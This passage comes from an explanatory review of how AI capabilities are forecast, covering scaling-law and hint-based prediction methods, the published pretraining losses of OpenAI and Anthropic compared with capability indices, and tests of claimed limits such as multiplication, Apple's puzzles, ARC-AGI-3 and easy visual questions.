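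But to make this prediction, Ruan and colleagues needed GPT-4's scores on the standard tests. They predicted one of its abilities from others, which is possible only once the model exists and can be tested. For a planned model, a forecaster must first estimate the combined scores. Pimpale and colleagues point out that this requires test results from other models in the same family.

Compute may not predict all three scores equally well, either. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that three combined scores accounted for about 95% of the variation in a larger set of models, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. If so, compute predicts a model's overall strength better than it predicts what the model will be especially good at.

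### Extrapolating by date

Companies now seldom publish how much compute they use, but their models' release dates are public. Pimpale and colleagues therefore compared forecasts based on compute with forecasts based on release date. They used each to predict test scores in three ways: directly, through the first of Ruan's combined scores, and through a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

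To check the methods on past data, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table shows the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period over six tests. This measure gives extra weight to large errors.

| Way of predicting the score | From compute | From release date |
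|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Dates may do better than a count of operations because they also reflect improvements in training methods. But a forecast by date works only while spending and research continue at their past pace. The check gives little evidence about long forecasts because some of the test periods lasted only two months. It also included few models that were the best of their time.

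In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method to forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, where a model fixes real problems in software projects, they predicted 54% for models with simple tools and 87% for models with the best tools and prompts available. Better tools and prompts therefore raised the forecast by 33 points, several times the typical error in the check on past data.

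They also forecast when models would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. Their best guess was December 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They warned that progress might be faster than forecast, because nearly all their data came from before companies began training models to reason at length.

### The best score for a given budget

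Zhang and colleagues estimated what score a developer can hope to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, after good post-training. Using results from thousands of downloadable models, they fitted an S-shaped boundary below which 98% of models should fall at each level of compute. At 10^24 operations, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

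They then checked whether the boundary stayed the same as post-training improved. On four of the six tests, the share of models from the following three months that scored below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the mathematics test, the boundary kept rising, and newer models exceeded it too often.

The 2-point error is in the share of models below the line, so it doesn't measure how far forecast scores were from real ones. Even a flat boundary that ignored compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. Zhang and colleagues also checked the boundary only at levels of compute that the older models already covered, so the results show that it was fairly stable over time, but not that it could be extended to a much larger model.

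### Getting more information from small models

Several newer methods look for signs of an ability in models that still fail the test. One is to finetune small models, which means giving them extra training on the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that scores start to rise in weaker models when those models are finetuned. They finetuned models on different numbers of examples and used a formula fitted to the results to predict when models without this finetuning would do better than chance. They tried this on four tests where larger public models had already passed that point. In some cases, they could correctly predict whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability. A fourfold increase covers only a little over half the distance between two rows of the S-curve table.

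Another way is to make the test easier. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that had read the solution influenced the choice of each token. Small models that scored near zero on their own began to succeed, and their scores rose smoothly as they got more help.

The method uses hints as a substitute for compute. It fits an S-curve whose position depends on b × x + c × H, where x is again the logarithm of compute and H is the size of the hint. The forecaster finds b by comparing models that received the same hint, and c by giving the same model different hints. For example, if b is 2 and c is 8, a hint containing half the solution helps as much as 100 times the compute. Scores from small models with hints can then fill in the part of the curve that only much larger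 models would reach unaided. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real test.

On a set of school mathematics problems, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations got no more than 2% right without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their curve to models trained with at most 10^20 operations and predicted the 10^23 model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, using hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

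The accuracy on Delphi required repeated training runs. With only one run for each amount of compute, the average error grew from 3.3 to 10.2 points, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that chance matters near a threshold. The third kind of hint also gave poor forecasts for post-trained models. All three kinds need problems with reliable written solutions, so they can't be used to predict whether a model will solve a problem that nobody has solved.

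Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also use written solutions, but they only have the model read them. A model that can't solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial step once it has read the steps before it. One of their 80 measures is how often the next token of the solution is among the model's five most probable choices. When a 7-billion-parameter model had completed about one-eighteenth of its training, they forecast its final score on each of ten tests, using a measure chosen for that test. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. Their method was the most accurate of the three on only five of the tests, but it avoided the largest errors.

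In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to make the forecast instead of using a fixed formula. The network receives a model's test scores so far and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 tokens, which contain detail that an average loss leaves out. After seeing the first 20% of a training run, it predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points. S-curves based on loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true later loss. A version of the network that received the average loss did worse on eight of ten standard tests than a version that received no loss.

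These two studies achieved their low errors on an easier problem than OpenAI's. In both, the researchers had already seen the early part of a training run and forecast the later part. The model's size and architecture, and usually its data, stay the same throughout such a run. Patel and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that their curves hold from one model size to another.

### When the forecasts work

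The small models need to belong to the same family as the large one, with the same training data and nearly the same recipe. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a consistent relation between loss and ability even when the architecture or tokenization changed, provided the pretraining data stayed the same. When Hu and colleagues applied their S-curves to model families left out of the fit, the errors were about four times as large as for new runs of models included in it.

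At least some of the small models must also score better than chance, preferably at more than one point on the slope. Finetuning the models, giving them hints or allowing them a very large number of attempts can help meet this condition, but only if someone has already turned the task into a test.

The third condition is that post-training stays the same, which matters more for some abilities than for others. Zhang and colleagues found that models with only pretraining scored close to the best attainable on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics. They estimate that the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems rose from 3% for the earliest models in their data to 94% for the latest, which date from early 2026. On a test that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

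A company that trains its own series of models can meet the first two conditions for many tests. It fails the third whenever it improves its reinforcement learning, which has produced the largest gains in mathematics and programming. Outside forecasters usually know neither the training data nor the compute, so they have to rely on release dates and public scores.

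## Whether pretraining loss still tracks ability

For years, outside researchers could study loss only in small or openly published models, because the leading companies kept their figures secret. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5, and on December 4 Kaplan replied with Anthropic's losses since the first Claude model of 2023. Both companies' losses have fallen over time, but not in step with ability. OpenAI's models became much more capable in 2024 and 2025 while their loss barely changed. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but scores on indices that combine many ability tests did not rise correspondingly faster.

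### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 then began to produce what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which was measured on different text.

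The losses are easier to picture as the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, which is e raised to the power of minus the loss. This probability was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%, though 50% has no special mathematical significance here.

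Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted where on this scale each ability would appear, and his objection applies to both numbers. People learned that 0.76 mattered for mathematics only after a model had reached it. The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 was formed in advance, but it isn't about a specific ability and is extrapolated from very few earlier cases.

### The bend in early 2026

Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, as the Swedish site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

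The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. It adds that OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokens are longer, so that the same code takes 5% fewer of them, a model that predicts the code equally well would have a loss per token about 5% higher, 0.96 instead of 0.91. This could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early part of the series look too flat. But the switch came in 2024, so it can't have caused the steep fall two years later.

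The small sample is less of a problem than it seems, because every model had the same test and any oddities in it affect them all. The sample's content may matter more. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text. Raschka mentions the share of code among the unglamorous choices that may explain some of the gains.

Anthropic's data make it less likely that the faster fall in loss is purely an artefact. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' losses. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

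In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives an explanation that centers on that flat stretch. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. It then fixed the problem, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and trained a few progressively larger models with computing capacity it previously couldn't use well. gw considers this the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

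Other evidence fits this account. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* says OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. If a company learns to reach the same loss with less compute and uses the saving to cut prices, its loss stays flat even though its research is advancing. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of about 0.876 in early 2025, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, scored about the same. So some of the fall in early 2026 only returned OpenAI to an earlier level, probably with a more efficient model.

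Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger runs. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, a personal view quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase. The modest size of Anthropic's training runs also suggests better methods matter a great deal.

The more dramatic explanation for the bend is that AI has begun to speed up the research itself. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make an individual researcher there more than twice as productive. But this is an estimate for one company from July 2026, and OpenAI's loss bent in February. The models just after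 the bend took months to train and relied on research from 2025, when coding agents were weaker. OpenAI's chief scientist also expects AI's big contribution to come later. Lorica reports that he thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

A backlog of delayed research is therefore the best explanation for most of the bend, though AI assistance may have contributed. If the backlog is the main cause, the steep slope should not last, because the backlog will run out. The average over the whole series would then be a better guide for forecasts. The loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.058 a year. If AI assistance is the main cause, the loss could fall even faster than it has since February.

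| Assumed fall in loss | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year, as before February 2026 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.058 a year, the average since GPT-3.5 | 1.0 year | 1.4 years |
| 0.156 a year, as since February 2026 | 5 months | 6 months |

Two forecasters who agree on every published loss could thus expect a model in Pachocki's range either within months or around 2030.

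### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but he objects to relying on it alone because reinforcement learning has made models much more capable with almost no change in loss. His examples use a capabilities index, which puts models on one scale even if they were evaluated on different tests.

Such an index can be built with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number a, which says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

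P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has a 50% chance of getting it right. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and another to 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this method to build an index of mathematical ability and scaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, as on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The size of a point depends on the method's assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same gain in usefulness as one from 140 to 150.

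Anthropic has its own version of ECI. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists these scores from the company's reply:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
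| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Across the four OpenAI models, the correlation between loss and score is close to zero. Four models that an author picked to make a point can't establish a general rule, but they do refute the idea that a lower loss always means a more capable finished model.

They also give a rough sense of how much each kind of training contributed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both date from before OpenAI's main models reasoned at length, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and a score 10 points higher. At that rate, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o would have required a drop in loss of about 0.06. Loss was falling by 0.022 a year, so that drop would have taken nearly three years, but OpenAI achieved the 22-point gain in less than one.

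Pretraining loss does not capture such gains because it measures how well a model predicts each token of a text that someone else has written, whereas o3 can try an approach, find a mistake and start again before it answers. OpenAI says that a chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news. A company could therefore make its models far better at using a chain of thought without visibly changing the loss.

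OpenAI's figures from 2024 and 2025 probably exaggerate how much progress happens at a fixed loss, since its pretraining barely improved in that period. Ivanov covered a wider range of developers and found that open-weight models improved about half as fast at a fixed loss as they did overall. Because he compared reasoning models with one another, the progress at a fixed loss does not come from the one-time gain from starting to reason at length. It must come from continuing improvements, such as better reinforcement learning or training data that help more on tests than with predicting text. His confidence interval is wide, but at either end of it both pretraining and other improvements contribute substantially.

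### The acceleration of 2024

If reinforcement learning adds ability that loss doesn't measure, the indices should have started rising faster when companies began using it on a large scale. Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures: ECI, its mathematics index, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete), and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some point, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the point forward and repeated the test.

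Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the first three measures best. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data are not enough to determine how fast progress will be from here. Epoch AI also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of longer chains of thought and extra compute for answering, which arrived over the same few months.

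WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. But only about a year of data came from before reasoning models, so a real change could have been missed. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Abilities that are harder to check may have improved more slowly.

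A trend drawn through the industry's best models can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separates the companies and finds that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's, whose ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. So each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. If OpenAI went from 7 points a year to 14, and Anthropic later went from 8 to 16, the best available score would rise by 14 points a year while OpenAI led and by 16 after Anthropic overtook it. Two industry-wide doublings would instead have taken the rate from 7 to 28.

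Many people attributed Anthropic's later acceleration to AI agents that help with its research. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. This is a simpler explanation, because OpenAI accelerated before agents were good enough to have caused it. But the timing doesn't fit perfectly. A contributor to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong discussion, points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering, nearly matching o1 on such tasks. That made people suspect that Anthropic was already using some reinforcement learning of this kind in 2024.

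Pretraining may also have contributed. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's index, on which the recent trend is 29 points a year. The data fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's argument against a jump alone does not rule out a jump combined with a moderate acceleration. The graph includes so few models that several such descriptions fit.

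If reinforcement learning did cause the accelerations, they may not last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion from about the time of GPT-5, suggests that companies were rapidly raising their reinforcement learning compute to match their pretraining compute. A company that starts at 1% of its pretraining compute can increase its reinforcement learning a hundredfold this way while only about doubling its total training bill. After that, another hundredfold increase would require a hundred times the budget. On this account, the long-run trend in time horizons would move forward by less than a year and then continue at its earlier pace.

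### Why the two measures bend at different times

The indices began rising faster in 2024, but OpenAI's loss did not begin falling faster until 2026, when the indices kept to their earlier trend. The 2026 mismatch is harder to explain. Reinforcement learning can raise scores at a constant loss, but a large fall in loss ought to raise scores as well. If the relation between loss and score from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 had held, a fall of 0.156 a year would have added about 56 points a year to OpenAI's scores, compared with 8 points a year at the earlier rate. A change of that size would be hard to miss, yet METR finds no break in early 2026 in either ECI or its own METR Capability Index, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

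On December 5, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. They think models differ both in how well they predict a single token, which the loss measures, and in how effectively they use many tokens of output to work on a problem. Both indices let models use output flexibly, so an improvement in either ability raises the score. The balance between the two has varied over the years in OpenAI's models. For example, a company's score might rise by 20 points in each of two years, with 18 points from better use of long output and 2 from a lower loss in the first year, and the reverse in the second. The index would then be a straight line, while the loss would bend sharply.

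The weakness of this explanation is that one kind of progress must happen to slow down just as the other speeds up. That would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. The explanation can be tested, because if it is right, scores on tests that require an immediate answer, without intermediate reasoning, should have started to rise faster in early 2026. The researchers offer it only as a possibility, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its main reports.

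The indices may also have missed a real acceleration. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An index depends on questions that some models get wrong, and if the strongest models answer nearly all of them correctly, their scores depend on small differences in the remaining errors. The steep part of OpenAI's loss series also covers less than a year and only a few models, so the matching part of an index is based on equally little data.

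A third possibility is that a given drop in loss now improves ability less than it used to. The estimate of 10 points for a 0.028 drop comes from a single pair of models without much reinforcement learning. A later model that reasons at length may gain less from lower loss, because it could have corrected many of the errors that a better pretrained model avoids. Nobody has published enough data to distinguish this explanation from METR's.

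### What loss can still forecast

Loss remains informative when little else changes. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and a higher score than GPT-4o. Anthropic's latest figures, which include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, show the same pattern. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. The November model may also have had better reinforcement learning, so pretraining may not account for all of its gain.

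The safest forecast from loss is that if a company gives two pretrained models the same post-training, the one with the lower loss will probably become more capable. To predict a finished model's score, the forecaster also needs to know how much reinforcement learning the company will do, how well it will work and how long the model will be allowed to think. Those factors produced a gain from GPT-4o to o3 that was more than twice the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

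## Whether the claimed limits have held

Critics have often backed their arguments with a task they expected language models to keep failing. Anyone can check such a claim by giving the task to later models, but what a success shows depends on how the model achieved it. If a larger transformer succeeds in a single pass, the architecture did not impose a limit at that level. If a model succeeds only by writing a chain of thought or running code, the limit may have been real for a single pass but not for the systems people use. If success requires a new architecture, the critics were right.

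### Multiplication and logic puzzles

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on three tasks that people solve by combining many simple steps. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in each house and which pet each person owns. The third was picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum, without picking two that were next to each other in the list. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 got 59% of products right when it multiplied two three-digit numbers.

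Lack of training did not explain the failures. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then solved new problems of the same sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. Showing it the full working for each problem didn't help with larger problems. Neither did continuing the training long after accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for one run.

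GPT-3 was more likely to solve a problem correctly when the intermediate calculations appeared often in its training data. Its answers did not always come from its written working. When it multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82% of its correct answers followed working with at least one error. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers largely match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of learning the procedure, and that telling a model to work step by step could not fix this.

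Dziri and colleagues also proved a version of LeCun's argument about accumulating errors that allows for recovery. Suppose each step makes a correct calculation wrong with probability ε, and a wrong one correct with probability c. After many steps, the chance that the calculation is correct approaches c / (c + ε). If ε is 1%, that chance is about 9% when c is 0.1%, and 90% when c is 9%. They assumed that c is very small, because a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck. That assumption is reasonable unless the model has learned to check its work.

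Later models can multiply longer numbers than GPT-4 could reliably handle, even without writing out the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested models on multiplying four-digit numbers without a chain of thought. Given ten solved examples, Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model got about 91% right, whereas GPT-4 often made mistakes with shorter numbers.

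Small models still do badly at multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five of them nearly 17,000 problems and allowed only ten tokens per answer, which left no room for working. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right with two-digit numbers and 2.6% with three-digit ones. A Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters got 26.5% right with three-digit numbers. More parameters didn't always help. Over the whole set, the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 got 61% right, compared with 56% for the 2-billion-parameter version.

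The larger Qwen model's wrong answers differed from the right ones by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. The model seems to compute the approximate size of the answer and some properties of its digits without computing every digit.

Long multiplication may be hard for transformers to learn, but no known theorem rules it out. Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can in theory solve all three of their tasks. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a transformer that had learned the task through a special training method, and finds that it correctly combined digits from distant positions. The paper attributes the usual failure to standard training, which does not push a network towards such a solution, and gives an example of an inductive bias that helps.

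*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how the problem is laid out. In long multiplication as children learn it, each step involves only two digits and a carry, so a network that works in a suitable layout does not need to connect distant digits. The paper also reports that adding parameters to a standard transformer does not help it multiply numbers longer than those it was trained on. Under both explanations, increasing size alone does not solve the problem. Companies avoid it by letting models write out their working or, as Bolton and colleagues note, use a tool for large calculations.

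### Apple's puzzles

Long chains of thought were supposed to fix such failures. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time and a simulator that checked every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

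On the easiest puzzles, versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answered without a long chain of thought did as well as or better than the versions that reasoned. On puzzles of medium difficulty, reasoning helped. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both versions scored zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at eight disks, which take 255. In River Crossing it failed with three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves.

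Two further results seemed especially damaging. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, even though they were well below their token limit. They also failed at about the same point when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt and the models only had to carry it out.

Critics soon found a mistake in the test. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that in River Crossing, N pairs can cross in a boat for k people if and only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Apple used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and Apple gave the models no credit on those puzzles. But three pairs can cross in a boat for two, and Claude failed there as well. The mistake therefore invalidates the results for six or more pairs,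 but it doesn't explain why the collapse began with smaller puzzles.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote, raises the other objection, that the test mistook a limit on output length for an inability to reason. If a move takes ten tokens, writing out the eight-disk solution once takes about 2,600 tokens, and the solution would first exceed the 64,000-token limit at 13 disks. However, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) notes that the format required the full list of moves at each step, so the length grew roughly with the square of the number of moves. By that count, eight disks would take more than 300,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues found that the models mostly stopped well short of the limit. Reaching the limit therefore can't be the direct cause of most failures, although a model may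 give up early on an answer that would not fit.

Compounding errors are a simpler explanation for much of the Tower of Hanoi result. If a model makes an error on 1% of its moves and never corrects one, it solves five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks 0.003% of the time. Accuracy would therefore appear to collapse even if the error rate per move were the same at every puzzle size. This does not explain everything, since Claude once made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Nor does it explain River Crossing, where errors came after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, which would fit Marcus's argument about generalization.

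*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system called MAKER solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A single model without checks could make at most about one error per 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of doing this. MAKER instead limits each model call to one move and has several calls vote on that move.

Voting can make errors very rare if they are independent. If each call is wrong 1% of the time and the system keeps asking until one answer leads by three votes, about one move in 970,000 would be wrong, and the whole task would succeed 34% of the time. With a lead of four, it would succeed 99% of the time. The method depends on knowing how to divide the task into small steps, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi and hard for most work. Still, it closed this gap without a larger model or a new architecture,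 though the paper acknowledges that a short computer program would also have done so.

### The ARC tests

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to be hard for a system that relies on stored skills. According to ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, the record on the first version was 39% in June 2024, six months before o3 did well on it. The improvement came from reinforcement learning and long chains of thought. This supports Chollet's criticism of pretraining but not the idea of a limit on transformers.

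ARC Prize responded with harder versions. The third, ARC-AGI-3, came out in 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, and then win. People can solve all the games. The leading models of early 2026 made almost no progress on them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

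Later the same year, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score depended on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for all companies and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra scored at least 96.7% with it at every setting of reasoning effort, compared with 17.5% to 38.6% at the lower settings in the standard harness.

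More than a third of the final score therefore depended on what the model could carry over from one move to the next. This bears on the argument that a model with fixed parameters can't learn from experience. Astra's parameters didn't change during a game, but it learned the rules of unfamiliar games from what it had seen and written. It also invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. But a game lasts hours at most, so the result is little evidence about work that takes a person months to learn.

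ARC Prize had expected models to need more moves than people even after they learned to win. Instead, with OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, this is a stronger result than the score. But his definition also depends on what a system already knows, and Astra had been trained on far more text than any person could read. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

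The scores can't show whether OpenAI also changed Astra's architecture, but there is other evidence that existing methods were enough. In July 2026, a system called Tycho scored 100% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho can have a model write a program that simulates the game, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Its developers could study the public games in advance, so the score is weaker evidence of learning than Astra's results on games that ARC Prize keeps private.

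### Easy questions that models still get wrong

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google looked for failures on easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four that differ only in details. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools.

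On a single try, the best five models were right 96 to 98% of the time. The main score is much stricter and requires a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. A model that attempts each question six times and gets 23 of the 24 answers right (96%) scores only 33% for the group. This is because four of the six attempts at the question with the wrong answer can be chosen in 15 ways, and only five of these avoid the error. On this measure the best five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

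These scores do not show that people are more reliable. Four people each answered one question from every group once, and 91% of their answers were right, below the best models' score on a single try. Kelly and colleagues had also dropped questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody measured whether a person would answer all four versions correctly four times. The questions are also not a fair sample of everyday requests, because the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

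The test does show that people and models fail on different things. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, including some of the multi-step logic that models failed at in 2023. The models did worst on images, and 73% of their wrong answers came from visual perception errors. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. In 40% of the cases that researchers examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

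*HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests models on 2,876 short questions about images, also finds consistent weaknesses on tasks that are easy for people. The questions range from reading text to tracking objects, so the weaknesses extend beyond counting mugs.

More reasoning helps little with images. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on images. This is probably because a chain of thought cannot recover a detail that the network missed when it processed the image.

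The same experiment shows that, as with multiplication, a stronger model can do without a chain of thought what a weaker one has to work out in writing. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model, answered 84% of questions correctly on a single try with high effort and 55% with no reasoning tokens. The newer Gemini 4 Argon got 94% with high effort and 89% at a setting for which it reported no reasoning tokens.

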